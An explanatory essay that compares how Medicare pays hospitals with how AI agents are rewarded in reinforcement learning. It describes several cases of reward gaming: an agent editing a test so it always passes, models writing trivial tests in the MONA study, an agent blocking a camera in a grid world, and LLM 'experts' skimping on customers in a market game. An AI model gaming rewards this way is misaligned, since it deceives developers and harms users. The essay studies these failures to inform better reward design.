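# Rewarding outcomes or supervising steps: what health-care payment reform shows about training AI agents

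## How providers are paid and how AI agents are rewarded

A health insurer paying a hospital and a developer training an AI agent must both choose which unit of work to reward. The insurer can pay a fee for every test and visit, or one price for the whole treatment. The developer can score every step the agent takes on a task, or only the finished result. In the United States, insurers have changed the unit several times since the early 1980s, and economists have measured how hospitals and doctors responded. The largest changes came through Medicare, the federal insurance program for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. AI developers faced this choice much later, when they began to train language models on long tasks with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system's behavior according to a numerical reward.

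### How Medicare pays for care

Under per-service payment, or fee-for-service, an insurer pays a provider (a doctor, hospital or nursing facility) separately for each visit, test, procedure or drug. Medicare still pays surgeons this way. Its average fee to the surgeon for a hip replacement in 2026 is $1,167, according to *National Average Medicare Payment Trends for Hip and Knee Surgeries* (2026), a table of Medicare rates from the law firm Epstein Becker & Green.

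Before the 1980s, Medicare reimbursed hospitals for what they had spent on patients. *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?* (Dafny, 2003) describes this as a cost-plus system, in which hospitals could always at least break even and so had little reason to economize. Some states tried paying a fixed rate per day instead. The 1983 congressional report *DRG Payment and the Use of Medical Technology* cites a study of nine state programs for setting hospital rates, which found that patients stayed longer in all the programs that paid by the day.

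In 1983 Congress replaced Medicare's cost reimbursement with a fixed price per hospital stay. There was little experience with this method. New Jersey had used it for two years in 26 hospitals, and Maryland in even fewer. Starting in October 1983, Medicare moved each hospital to the new prices when the hospital's accounting year began. Dafny gives October 1984 as the start, perhaps because the government's fiscal year 1984 began in October 1983.

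To set the price, Medicare assigns each stay to a diagnosis-related group (DRG), a category of patients who need broadly similar resources. The assignment depends mainly on the patient's principal diagnosis, other recorded conditions and any surgery. Each DRG has a weight, which expresses the expected cost of its patients relative to the average across all patients. The core of the formula appears in CMS's *Acute Inpatient PPS*, a guide from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency that runs Medicare:

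price of the stay = base rate × DRG weight

In fiscal year 2026, which ended in September, the national base rate for a hospital's operating costs was $6,752.61. It has since risen to $6,848.98, according to the hospital association IHA. A hip or knee replacement without major complications belongs to DRG 470, which had a weight of 1.9289 in 2026. Multiplying that weight by the 2026 base rate gives a price of $13,025. With a major complication, the operation belongs to DRG 469, which had a weight of 3.0332 and a price of $20,482. The gap of almost $7,500 gives hospitals a reason to record complications generously, a practice known as upcoding.

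MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, describes the other parts of the calculation in *Hospital Acute Inpatient Services Payment System* (2024). Medicare adjusts the price for local wages, adds money for teaching hospitals and for hospitals with many low-income patients, and makes a separate payment toward buildings and equipment. It also shares the cost of extreme cases. In fiscal 2026, if a hospital's costs for a stay exceeded its normal payment by more than about $40,400, Medicare covered 80 percent of the costs above that threshold in most cases. For a DRG 470 patient at a hospital with no other adjustments, the threshold was above $54,000 in costs. Below it, the hospital keeps any money left over from the payment and covers any overrun itself.

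The DRG price covers the hospital stay and related outpatient services in the three days before it. The surgeon and the nursing facility that cares for the patient afterward bill separately. Per-episode payment, or bundled payment, puts all of these bills under one price. As epocrates explains in *CMS expands mandatory joint replacement model to most hospitals* (2026), the hospital then bears responsibility for what the operation and all related care cost, up to a set number of days after the surgery. Medicare tested this on joint replacements in a few dozen metropolitan areas for nearly nine years. An expanded version, CJR-X, becomes mandatory nationwide on January 1, 2028, with exceptions for some hospitals, according to CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026). The episode runs from the surgery through the first 90 days of recovery, Becker's reports in *CMS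 finalizes 2.3% hospital pay bump, mandatory joint replacement model*.

"One price" is a simplification. Under CJR-X, every provider still bills Medicare for each service as usual, as *CMS Finalizes Nationwide Expansion of Joint Replacement Bundled Payment Model*, a notice from the nursing-home association AHCA/NCAL, explains. Afterward, Medicare adds up the bills, compares the total with a target price and settles the difference with the hospital, taking quality into account. The hospital carries the financial risk, including the risk from other providers' bills.

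The widest unit of payment is the person, as in Medicare Advantage, where private insurers now run the coverage for more than half of Medicare's beneficiaries. Medicare pays the insurer a fixed monthly sum for each member, with more for members in poor health, and the insurer must pay for the member's covered care for the year. The insurer may pass a per-person sum on to a medical group. It may also pay hospitals and doctors by the service or by the stay, so a doctor can be paid by a different unit than the insurer is.

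### One more day of rehabilitation

Suppose a 74-year-old woman has a hip replacement without major complications. She spends two nights in the hospital and ten days in a separate nursing facility, where she relearns to walk. The staff then consider keeping her for an eleventh day. Assume that each day of care costs the facility $450, and that it charges $600 per day when it can bill by the day.

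| Payment rule | Nursing facility | Hospital | Payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per service | Gains $150 | No change | Medicare pays $600 |
| Cost reimbursement | Recovers its $450 | No change | Medicare pays $450 |
| Fixed price per hospital stay | Gains $150 | No change | Medicare pays $600 |
| Per episode | Gains $150 | Loses $600 at settlement | Medicare pays $600, then recovers it from the hospital |
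| Yearly sum per person | Gains $150 if the insurer pays by the day | No change | The private insurer pays $600 and receives nothing extra |

Under cost reimbursement, payment for an occupied bed helps to cover the building and the night staff. The 1983 congressional report describes the resulting incentive to keep beds full, either by admitting more patients or by keeping them longer.

When a hospital is paid a fixed price per stay, who pays for an extra day of care depends on where the patient spends it. If she spends it on the hospital ward, the hospital pays for the nursing and earns nothing more. If she spends it in a nursing facility, the facility bills Medicare separately. The hospital therefore gains by discharging her early. To limit this, Medicare pays the hospital a daily rate instead of the full price for certain DRGs when a patient leaves for a nursing facility at least a day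 sooner than is typical. DRG 470 is one of these, but its typical stay (the geometric mean) is only 1.9 days, according to Kentucky Medicaid's *Inpatient Hospital* price table, so even a patient who leaves after one night does not leave early enough to trigger the daily rate.

Per-episode payment gives the hospital and the nursing facility conflicting incentives. In this example the bills come to $13,025 for the hospital stay, $1,167 for the surgeon and $6,000 for ten days of rehabilitation, or $20,192 in all. If the target price is $21,000, the hospital receives the difference of $808, ignoring quality adjustments. An eleventh day cuts that to $208, while the facility still earns its $150. The hospital therefore has a reason to arrange a shorter stay in the facility or send the patient straight home. Hospitals in Medicare's pilot did reduce their use of such facilities.

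The extra day may also help the patient. Under per-service payment, nobody's income depends on whether it does. Under per-episode payment, the hospital's income can depend on it, because if the day prevents a fall and a second hospital stay within the 90 days, the hospital avoids a far larger charge against its target. With a fixed price per stay, the hospital would be paid again for the second admission, although Medicare separately cuts payments by up to 3 percent at hospitals with too many readmissions. A private insurer that receives a yearly sum would also save money if the patient didn't fall. It would save still more if the patient never had the operation, whereas a hospital paid by the stay or the episode is paid only if it operates.

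### How an AI agent learns from a reward

An AI agent is a system, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task through a series of actions. A coding agent, for example, runs a command, reads the output and chooses the next command. A trajectory is the sequence of steps an agent takes on one task, from the first action to the delivered result.

*Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) sets out the field's standard terms: a state *s*, an action *a*, a reward *r* and a policy *π*. For a coding agent, the state is the task description and everything the agent has read and done so far. The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions. In practice it is the language model itself, which gives each possible next action a probability. After each action, the computer returns some output, and both are added to the state. This continues until the agent submits its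 work. The training program then computes the reward and adjusts the model's parameters to make actions with good results more probable and actions with bad results less so. The reward is only a number in this calculation, and the agent does not get to keep it. Developers repeat this process over many tasks.

An outcome reward depends only on the final result of the trajectory. For a coding task, it might be 1 if the finished program passes a set of automatic tests and 0 if it fails. With process supervision, each step gets its own training signal or approval. The signal can come from a person, a checking program or another AI model. In some arrangements, the agent has to wait for approval before carrying out a proposed step.

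Suppose an AI agent is asked to fix an online shop's checkout, which rejects every order placed on February 29. The agent runs the tests to see what fails, finds the function that checks dates, rewrites an unrelated settings file, corrects the leap-year rule in the function, and then reruns the tests and submits the code. The tests pass, so the outcome reward is 1. Correcting the rule made the tests pass and rewriting the settings file was wasted work, but the reward doesn't distinguish between the two steps. Working out which steps caused a good or bad result is called the credit assignment problem.

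### One score for the whole trajectory

One widely used training method leaves that problem unsolved and relies on repetition. The Chinese lab DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) in 2024. For each task, the current model makes a group of separate attempts, and each attempt *i* receives one final score *Rᵢ*. The training program converts the score into an advantage, which measures how much better the attempt did than the rest of its group:

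*Aᵢ* = (*Rᵢ* − mean score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose the model attempts the checkout repair four times, and two attempts pass. The rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so each passing attempt has an advantage of +1 and each failing attempt −1. Basic GRPO applies that number to everything the model wrote in the attempt. All five steps of the successful repair get +1, including the pointless change to the settings file. If a failed attempt found the right function and corrected the leap-year rule, then broke something else just before submitting, its good steps get −1 along with the bad one.

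Training can still work, because over many attempts these errors partly cancel. A pointless edit appears in failing attempts about as often as in passing ones, so its average credit is near zero. The correct repair appears mostly in passing attempts, so its average credit is positive. This process requires many attempts, and the model learns nothing from a task if all four attempts pass or all four fail, because every score then equals the mean. The size of the credit also depends on how the other attempts at the task turn out. If only one of the four passes, its advantage is about +1.73, and each of the three failures gets about −0.58.

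### A score for each step

A process reward model is a separate model that scores the individual steps of a trajectory. In the most common design that Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, describe, it reads the task *x* and the agent's work up to step *t*, written *s*₁:ₜ, and returns a number between 0 and 1:

*rₜ* = σ(*f*(*x*, *s*₁:ₜ))

Here *f* is a neural network that produces a raw score, and σ is a function that maps that score to a value between 0 and 1. To train the network, developers collect labeled steps, typically with 1 for a correct step and 0 for a faulty one, and adjust *f* until the scores are close to the labels. For PRM800K, an early collection, people labeled mathematical solutions line by line. That is slow and expensive, so later projects produce many of their labels automatically. Some newer process reward models write a critique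 of the step before they score it.

Developers can use the step scores in place of the outcome reward or add them to it. One simple way to add them, chosen here for illustration, is to take the GRPO advantage and raise or lower it according to how each step compares with the average step in the same trajectory:

credit for step *t* = *A* + *w* × (*rₜ* − average step score)

The weight *w* sets how much the process reward model's scores count. If the model gives the pointless edit 0.2 and each of the other four steps 0.9, the average score is 0.76.

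| Step | Outcome only | Step score | Credit if *w* = 1 | Credit if *w* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Run the tests | +1 | 0.9 | +1.14 | +1.28 |
| 2. Find the date function | +1 | 0.9 | +1.14 | +1.28 |
| 3. Rewrite an unrelated settings file | +1 | 0.2 | +0.44 | −0.12 |
| 4. Correct the leap-year rule | +1 | 0.9 | +1.14 | +1.28 |
| 5. Rerun the tests and submit | +1 | 0.9 | +1.14 | +1.28 |

With a weight of 1, the update still makes the pointless edit slightly more likely, though less so than the useful steps. Discouraging the edit takes a weight of 2. A developer who raises the weight also relies more on the process reward model, which predicts whether a step was good, while the automatic tests at least ran the finished code.

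## What the comparison claims and where it could fail

Paying a fee for each service is partly like scoring each step, and paying one price for an episode is partly like giving one reward for a trajectory. They are alike in the size of the unit that earns a reward, which is what "fine" and "coarse" describe. A payer or developer also has to decide what to check before giving the reward and who bears the cost of extra work.

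### Three separate choices

Per-episode payment covers a large unit of care, but it does not pay for good results. The hospital in the hip-replacement example would have received the same DRG price if the patient had gone home with a bad limp. A major complication during the stay can even raise the price, although Medicare ignores some complications it considers preventable. A 90-day episode gives the hospital more of a stake in the result, but the hospital still collects the full price if the new hip works badly and the patient needs no further care. An outcome reward for this operation would depend on a result such as whether the patient could climb a flight of stairs three months later.

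In health care, the payment rule also determines who pays for extra work, as the eleventh day of rehabilitation showed. In AI training, the developer pays for the computing an extra step uses, and the agent's reward stays the same unless the developer penalizes length.

| Rule | Rewarded unit | What the rewarder checks | Who bears the cost of an extra act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-service fee | One visit, test or procedure | That the provider billed for the act | The payer, through the fee |
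| DRG price | One hospital stay | The diagnoses and procedures on record | The hospital |
| Readmission penalty | A hospital's record over several years | A result: how many patients came back within 30 days | The hospital |
| Outcome reward | One trajectory | A result, such as whether the code passes its tests | The developer, unless the reward includes a charge for length |
| Process reward | One step | The quality of the step, as a person or model judges it | The developer, unless the reward includes a charge for length |

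A DRG price and an outcome reward both cover a whole job, but they differ in what the payer or developer checks and in who pays for the work. Evidence on DRGs shows what providers do when they must pay for the work out of one price. Readmission penalties are a closer guide to what happens when a developer rewards a passed test.

Per-service fees also differ from process rewards in that Medicare pays most claims without examining how well the provider did the work, while a process reward model is built to judge the work.

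### Hard cases

DRGs are less coarse than they first appear, because some treatment decisions change the payment. Suppose an elderly man arrives at a hospital with a broken hip. His stay belongs to a surgical DRG if surgeons repair the hip, and to a medical DRG with a much lower price if the hospital treats the fracture without an operation. Another scan or another night on the ward leaves the payment unchanged, but operating raises it substantially, so the DRG is a fixed price for scans and nights and close to a fee for service for the operation. To classify a payment rule, it helps to ask whether the reward changes when the provider adds one particular act and nothing else.

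*Math-Shepherd* (2023), a method for training models on mathematics problems, scores individual steps but bases those scores on final answers. To score a step, a model completes the solution several times from that point. In one version, the score is the share of completions that reach the correct answer. In another, the step gets full marks if any completion reaches it.

In the checkout repair from the previous section, the first version might score the agent's steps as follows. The agent finds the function that checks dates, and six of eight completions from there pass the tests, so the step scores 0.75. The agent then rewrites the unrelated settings file. Six of eight completions still pass, so this pointless edit also scores 0.75. If the agent then edits the test for February 29 so that it always passes, all eight completions succeed and the edit scores 1, although a human reviewer would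 have rejected it. The developer gets a score for every step, but each score has the same weaknesses as the final test.

Other methods of process supervision spread credit for the outcome across the steps afterward. *DeltaTTG* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this approach, which it uses, from scoring steps directly. A separate model estimates how many more tokens, or fragments of text, the agent must write to finish the task. In a trajectory with a positive advantage, the steps that reduce this estimate the most get the most credit, and nobody has to judge whether any step was right. With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the method raised the average score on three benchmarks from 67.1 under plain GRPO to 72.9.

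*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, reports that even GRPO implicitly gives something like step-level credit. It suggests that the boundary between outcome and process supervision depends on where in training that credit is computed. For a comparison with health care, the evidence used to assign the credit matters more than where it is computed. If all the evidence comes from the final test, an agent that passes without doing the task properly still gets the credit, however finely the developer divides it among the steps.

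Rewarding each step does not stop an agent from learning to set up a later reward, either. In *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. It received one reward for valid tests and another for code that passed them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, which maximizes the sum of the two rewards, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that almost any code could pass. The paper's alternative trains each step only on its own reward plus an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be. The forecast must not use what actually happened next.

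Heath (2026) argues in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that this condition is a matter of degree. Approval can rest on the overseer's own judgment, or it can depend increasingly on achieved results until the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning again. In a toy grid world, an agent could cheat by blocking a camera and scoring twice. It did so in 91.5 percent of cases under ordinary reinforcement learning and never under ideal approval. Heath then replaced the ideal overseer with a trained model. In the best of several short training runs, the agent still never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent under ideal approval.

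### The argument from payment to training

The case for using evidence from health care has three premises:

1. Agents respond to what is rewarded.
2. The rewarder sees less of the work than the agent does.
3. The pattern of the response follows from the incentive and not from human motives.

If all three hold, the ways hospitals and doctors responded to payment reform help predict how AI agents will game the same kind of reward.

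Researchers have published parts of this argument. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies an economic model of workers with several duties to AI agents, and concludes that the agents will neglect whatever the evaluation leaves out. *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats the recoding of patients under Medicare as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once it is a target. In the paper's simulated hospital, care teams more than doubled their selection of easy patients when the researchers increased audits to stop upcoding. The teams followed formulas taken from health economics, so the simulation illustrates the theory more than it tests it. The further step, from hospital prices to rewards for AI agents, is an inference from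 work of this kind.

### Does an AI agent have costs to save?

Reinforcement learning changes a model's behavior in response to reward, but the change may not resemble a hospital's response to payment. A hospital paid a fixed price saves money by omitting a test, while a model rewarded only for the outcome gains nothing by omitting one.

Suppose all four attempts at the checkout repair pass the automatic tests. Two of them include a sixth step, which checks that the new code does not expose customers' card numbers. The tests do not cover this, so every attempt scores 1 and every advantage is zero. The model therefore becomes neither more nor less likely to make the check.

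The developer now subtracts 0.01 per step to save computing. The five-step attempts score 0.95 and the six-step attempts 0.94. The mean is 0.945 and the standard deviation 0.005, so GRPO gives the shorter attempts an advantage of +1 and the longer ones −1. In the earlier example, the same numbers separated attempts that passed from attempts that failed. A tiny charge for length can therefore push hard against an unrewarded safety check. (Some versions of GRPO do not divide by the standard deviation, and there the push would be far weaker.)

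A limit on computing can have a similar effect without any charge. Wang and Huang assume that an agent has a finite budget, so effort spent on one aspect of quality is unavailable for another. This assumption fits an agent close to its limit on steps or text, but it matters much less for one that finishes with most of its budget unused.

Costs also matter when companies sell access to agents. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, argue that charging by the token can encourage wordy agents, while a flat subscription can encourage a provider to skimp on quality. Their example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which became worse at complex engineering tasks. Its creator, Boris Cherny, attributed the decline to letting the model decide how long to think and setting the default effort to medium. The economists treat an agent as if it weighed payment against cost, and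 they acknowledge that this partly conflates the agent with the company behind it. Here, the company chose the settings, much as a hospital's managers might cut staffing under a fixed price, so the model itself need not have learned to save money.

The health-care evidence on skimping is therefore most relevant where a developer penalizes an agent for length or computing use, or where a company profits from using less computing. Without such a penalty, an agent may still neglect unrewarded work, but mainly because nothing in training teaches it to do that work.

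### What the rewarder can see

Medicare sees the codes that a hospital writes on its own claim for payment. A developer can store every command an agent runs, and the software around the agent usually writes this log, so the agent has less opportunity to falsify it than a hospital has to embellish a diagnosis. The developer can also return to any step and run the rest of the task again, as *Math-Shepherd* does. An insurer can't rerun part of a patient's hospital stay to find out whether she would have recovered without a scan.

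The steps recorded in a log still have to be assessed. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines outcome supervision as a setting where the learner has the full trajectory, including every intermediate state, but no labels showing which steps were correct. If an agent makes four attempts at each of 1,000 tasks, at 50 steps per attempt, it produces 200,000 steps. At one minute per step, a reviewer would need more than 3,300 hours to read them. To reduce that work, the developer can choose to label only every tenth step, or use another model to label the steps, in which case that model's mistakes become part of the reward.

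Some failures contain no identifiable bad step. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to judge whether a piece of work had succeeded, then measured how well they could locate the first error in it. Training helped less with agent tasks than with mathematics. The paper's explanation is that agents often fail because they omit an action or gather too little evidence, which need not produce a visibly wrong step. Skimping on hospital care can be hard to detect for the same reason, since a test that nobody ordered does not appear in the record as a mistake.

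The log may also omit the agent's reasons. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) considers systems in which one AI agent delegates work to others. It argues that monitoring everything the other agents do would take a lot of resources, and that much of the relevant information would remain inaccessible to the supervising agent. An agent may compose its explanation for a decision only after making it. Developers may not be able to read a model's written reasoning, and that reasoning would reveal less if models did more of it in internal numbers instead of words.

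Overall, a developer has much better records than an insurer. This weakens the parallel with upcoding, at least where the reward depends on a log the agent cannot edit. It does less to weaken the parallel with skimping.

### Planning and selection

An AI agent can game a reward without being greedy. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent told to "resolve tickets quickly", which closes customers' requests without solving their problems. Nobody can specify an objective completely, so an agent can meet the written objective without achieving its purpose. Economists often treat people and firms "as if" they maximized some quantity, without claiming to describe their thoughts. Wang and Huang treat AI agents the same way. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) likewise models an agent that behaves as if it valued the future, and makes no claim about its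 inner life.

Hospitals and AI agents discover ways to game a reward differently. Hospital managers can read next year's prices and change their coding before those prices take effect. A model in training usually learns a trick only after an attempt happens to use it and scores well. If a trick appears in one attempt out of 10,000, a training run of 4,000 attempts has about a one-in-three chance of producing it at all. In a run of 400,000 it should appear about 40 times, and each success makes it more common. Health-care evidence is therefore little help in predicting how soon an AI agent will start to game a reward. It also doesn't set a limit on the methods an agent might use, since a long search can find tricks that no hospital manager would think of.

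A capable model can also read about an incentive and plan around it, so the distinction is not absolute. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) tests this in a game modeled on markets such as medicine and car repair. Four experts compete for four customers, who each have a serious or a minor problem and cannot tell which. The expensive treatment costs the expert 6 and solves either problem. The cheap treatment costs 2 and solves only a minor problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 played both roles for 16 rounds, and the researchers compared it with people in an earlier laboratory experiment. The table shows how often experts chose the cheap treatment for a serious problem when customers could not track an expert's reputation.

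| Expert | Expert may charge either price | Expert must charge for the treatment given |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 53% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated objective | 99.8% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, told to maximize its own payoff | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5.1, told to care only about fairness | 2% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.1, told to maximize the joint payoff | 6% | 3% |

People and the model both skimped, which supports the third premise, but they did so by very different amounts and the remedy affected them differently. Making experts charge for the treatment they gave raised efficiency in the human market from 13 to 34 percent of the possible gains, but lowered it from 47 to 9 percent with GPT-5.1 and no stated objective. The model was also told its payoffs in written instructions to play a participant and stay in character, so the experiment does not show what a model would learn if those payoffs were its training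 reward. The results suggest that health-care evidence is more useful for identifying the kinds of gaming to look for than for predicting how large they will be or what will fix them.

### Assigned tasks and professional ethics

A hospital can close a ward that loses money or refer an expensive patient elsewhere. In training, the developer chooses the tasks and the agent has to attempt them, so it cannot select easy cases unless it can decline a task or choose which parts of it to do. This difference also affects what happens when a developer blocks another form of gaming. In Wang and colleagues' simulation, the hospital responded to audits by turning patients away. An agent that cannot refuse a task would have to respond differently, or not at all.

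Clinicians also have professional ethics, and licenses to lose. Wang and colleagues represent this concern for patients with a simple formula, in which a care team values

*α* × (revenue − cost) + *β* × patients' health

along with bonuses and fatigue. A larger *β* makes the team less responsive to profit. Even people without a professional code show some restraint. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, ran a one-round version of the treatment game with people recruited online, and their markets generally did better than those with AI experts, partly because the human experts cared about their customers. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently planned to cheat as an expert, unless its instructions told it to consider the customer's payoff.

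A developer may be able to train a disposition that works like *β*. The fairness instruction in the GPT-5.1 experiment nearly eliminated skimping, though an instruction is easier to remove than a trained habit. Farquhar and colleagues say that a model's trained character could also lead it to pursue hacks that its reward does not directly encourage. A disposition is also less secure in a model than in a doctor. Payment may gradually erode a doctor's professional standards, but reinforcement learning directly changes the parameters that produce a model's restraint, so a reward that favors cheating can remove that restraint.

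## Why every unit of reward distorts effort

A doctor's concern for patients limits how far a payment rule can push treatment up or down. Ellis and McGuire (1986), in *Provider Behavior Under Prospective Reimbursement*, worked out how the payment should depend on the strength of that concern. In their model, a doctor decides how many hospital services a patient receives, and values

hospital's profit + *α* × patient's benefit

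The weight *α* plays the same role as *β* in the simulated hospital described earlier. A doctor with an *α* of 1, a "perfect agent" in the paper's terms, values a dollar of benefit to the patient as much as a dollar of profit. A doctor with an *α* of 0 cares only about profit. Ellis and McGuire expected most doctors to fall in between, because doctors need access to hospitals and hospitals can use that need to press them for savings.

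### Choosing the fee for one service

Suppose that *q* hospital services give a patient a benefit worth 10*q* − *q*²/2, and that each service costs the hospital 4. The next service is then worth about 10 − *q*, which falls from almost 10 at the start to nothing after the tenth service. Beyond that, more care does harm, for example because a longer stay brings a risk of infection. The best quantity is 6, where another service is worth what it costs.

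The payer offers a fixed sum *F* per case plus a fee *r* per service. If *α* is 0.5, the doctor chooses *q* to maximize

*F* + *rq* − 4*q* + 0.5 × (10*q* − *q*²/2)

One more service changes the profit by *r* − 4 and adds 0.5 × (10 − *q*) to the benefit as the doctor values it. The doctor stops when these add up to zero, at *q* = 2 + 2*r*.

| Payment rule | Fee per service | Services | Patient's benefit | Cost | Net benefit |
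|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure case price | 0 | 2 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Mixed payment | 2 | 6 | 42 | 24 | 18 |
| Full cost reimbursement | 4 | 10 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Fee above cost | 5 | 12 | 48 | 48 | 0 |

In this example, a pure case price and full cost reimbursement waste the same amount, the first through too little care and the second through too much. The last row resembles the nursing facility that charged $600 for a day of care that cost $450. When a service earns a profit, the doctor keeps providing it past the point where it helps the patient.

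The fixed sum *F* does not affect the number of services, so a higher case price buys no extra care. If Medicare first set the price at 40, the old cost of ten services, the hospital would provide two and keep 32. Ellis and McGuire expected Medicare to lower its prices as hospitals economized. Lower prices would return the money to Medicare, but the patient would still get two services.

The best fee follows from the doctor's stopping point. For a service that costs *c*, the doctor stops when *r* − *c* + *α* × (value of the next service) = 0. At the best quantity, the next service is worth *c*. Substituting gives

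*r* = (1 − *α*) × *c*

Ellis and McGuire state the same rule as a share of cost. The payer should reimburse a fraction 1 − *α* of what the hospital spends, and this fraction is zero for a perfect agent (*α* = 1).

The rule assumes that the payer can count the services, that each costs the same, and that patients accept whatever the doctor recommends. It also requires the payer to know *α*. If the payer sets the fee at 2 but the true *α* is 0.25, the patient gets two services instead of six, and the net benefit drops from 18 to 10. If the true *α* is 1, the patient gets eight services and the net benefit is 16. In this example, overestimating a doctor's concern for patients reduces the net benefit more than underestimating it.

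Ellis and McGuire suggest estimating *α* by comparing how strongly patients and providers respond to money. In the example, an informed patient who had to pay 1 more per service would want one fewer, while a doctor whose fee fell by 1 would provide two fewer, so *α* is the ratio of these responses, one half. They cite an experiment in Seattle, where a health plan that received a fixed sum per member had about 40 percent fewer hospital admissions than fully insured fee-for-service care. This suggests that providers respond strongly, but Ellis and McGuire warn against calculating *α* directly from such figures, partly because these plans also had to attract members.

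The payment rule may also change *α* over time. Under a case price, a hospital gains by recruiting doctors who put less weight on patients' benefit, so a fee that suited the original doctors may be too low for their successors.

A fee per service also helps when patients differ in how much care they need. Suppose the payer spends 24 on an average patient, either as a fixed case price or as 12 plus 2 per service. On a patient who receives one service, the hospital makes a profit of 20 under the case price and 10 under the mixed payment. On a patient who receives ten, it loses 16 under the case price and 8 under the mixed payment. Mixed payment therefore weakens the incentive to admit people who barely need care and turn away people who need a lot. The health economist Newhouse describes the choice of how much cost providers bear as a trade-off between efficiency and this kind of selection,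 which Ellis modeled in 1998. A payer worried about selection would set the fee above (1 − *α*) × *c*.

Suppose an AI agent's reward captures half of the user's benefit from extra steps, and each step costs the developer 4 in computing. If nothing is deducted from the reward for each step, the agent takes ten steps, as if it were fully reimbursed. If the developer deducts 2 per step, it takes six. If the developer deducts the full 4, it takes only two, the same as a doctor under a pure case price. When a reward captures only part of the benefit, deducting the whole cost of the work leads the agent to do too little.

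### Several duties, one bonus

A single fee can correct the doctor's choice because care in this model has only one dimension. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers jobs with several duties, some of which the employer cannot measure. Its main example is a proposal to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing.

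In the model, the worker divides effort among tasks and bears a private cost that depends on the whole mix. The employer sees a noisy signal of some tasks and pays a salary plus a bonus proportional to the signal. When only basic skills are measurable and the teacher does not mind risk, the best bonus is

value of measured effort − displacement × value of unmeasured effort

Displacement is the amount of unmeasured effort the teacher drops for each extra unit of measured effort. Suppose an hour of either kind of teaching is worth 10. If an extra hour on basic skills displaces half an hour of creative teaching, the best bonus is 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 5. If creative teaching is worth 30 an hour, the best bonus is −5, so the employer should discourage extra time on basic skills even though it has some value. Displacement can also be negative. If students who read well are easier to teach creatively,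 and an extra hour on basic skills leads the teacher to add half an hour of creative teaching, the best bonus rises to 15. When the best bonus is positive, it should be smaller for a teacher who dislikes risk, especially if test scores are noisy.

Sometimes it is best to pay no bonus at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a homeowner who can measure a contractor's punctuality but not courtesy or attention to detail. They assume that the contractor can shift effort freely between punctuality and these other qualities, and that a job done with neither courtesy nor attention to detail is worthless. Any bonus for punctuality then draws all of the contractor's effort to it, so the homeowner does best to pay a fixed price, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk.

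The result holds only if the contractor will do some work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working up to a point and will divide that effort as asked. For an AI model, the closest thing to a fixed wage is no further reinforcement learning on the task, so the model keeps the habits it acquired in earlier training. Forgoing that further training makes sense only if the model already does the unmeasured part of the job reasonably well.

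Holmstrom and Milgrom support the theory with evidence from business. Research on electronics firms found that the difficulty of measuring individual sales best predicted whether a firm employed its own salespeople instead of using independent representatives, who typically work for stronger incentives. In fast food, franchise owners kept at least 90 percent of extra sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus for sales or profit. These patterns fit the theory, although firms that employ their own staff may differ in other ways.

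Employers can also change which tasks each job includes. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that it can be better to put the easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another, so that a strong bonus for the first job cannot draw effort away from the second. In the checkout repair, a developer could reward one agent for passing the tests and give the security review to another agent that isn't rewarded for passing them.

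### The distortion index for AI agents

In March 2026, Wang and Huang applied this theory to AI agents, using five assumptions that they call axioms.

| Assumption | Example for a coding agent | Role in the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Quality has several dimensions | Code should work, be secure and be easy to read | There is something to neglect |
| Evaluation is finite | The tests cover only whether the code works | Some dimensions earn no reward |
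| Optimization is effective | Training favors code that passes | The agent responds to the reward |
| Resources are finite | Effort spent on tests is unavailable for security | Improving one dimension costs another |
| Tools interact | A web browser and a payment system create new risks together | Needed only for the claim about agents with many tools |

The agent gives a weight of *λ* to its reward and 1 − *λ* to what the user really values. The second weight does roughly what *α* does for the doctor. For each dimension of quality, Wang and Huang define a distortion index:

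*D* = [*λ* × reward weight + (1 − *λ*) × true weight] ÷ true weight

An unmeasured dimension has a reward weight of zero, so its index is 1 − *λ*. The agent will put too much effort into dimensions with a high index and too little into those with a low index. A developer could in principle calculate the index before releasing an agent by asking experts for the true weights and testing how much the reward changes with each dimension.

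Take two equally important dimensions, each with a true weight of 1. Effort *e* on either one produces quality √*e*, and the agent has 10 units of effort. The user would want 5 units on each. Now suppose the developer measures only the first dimension, with a reward weight of 1, and *λ* is 0.5. The first dimension has an index of 1 and the second an index of 0.5, so the agent maximizes

√*e*₁ + 0.5 × √*e*₂

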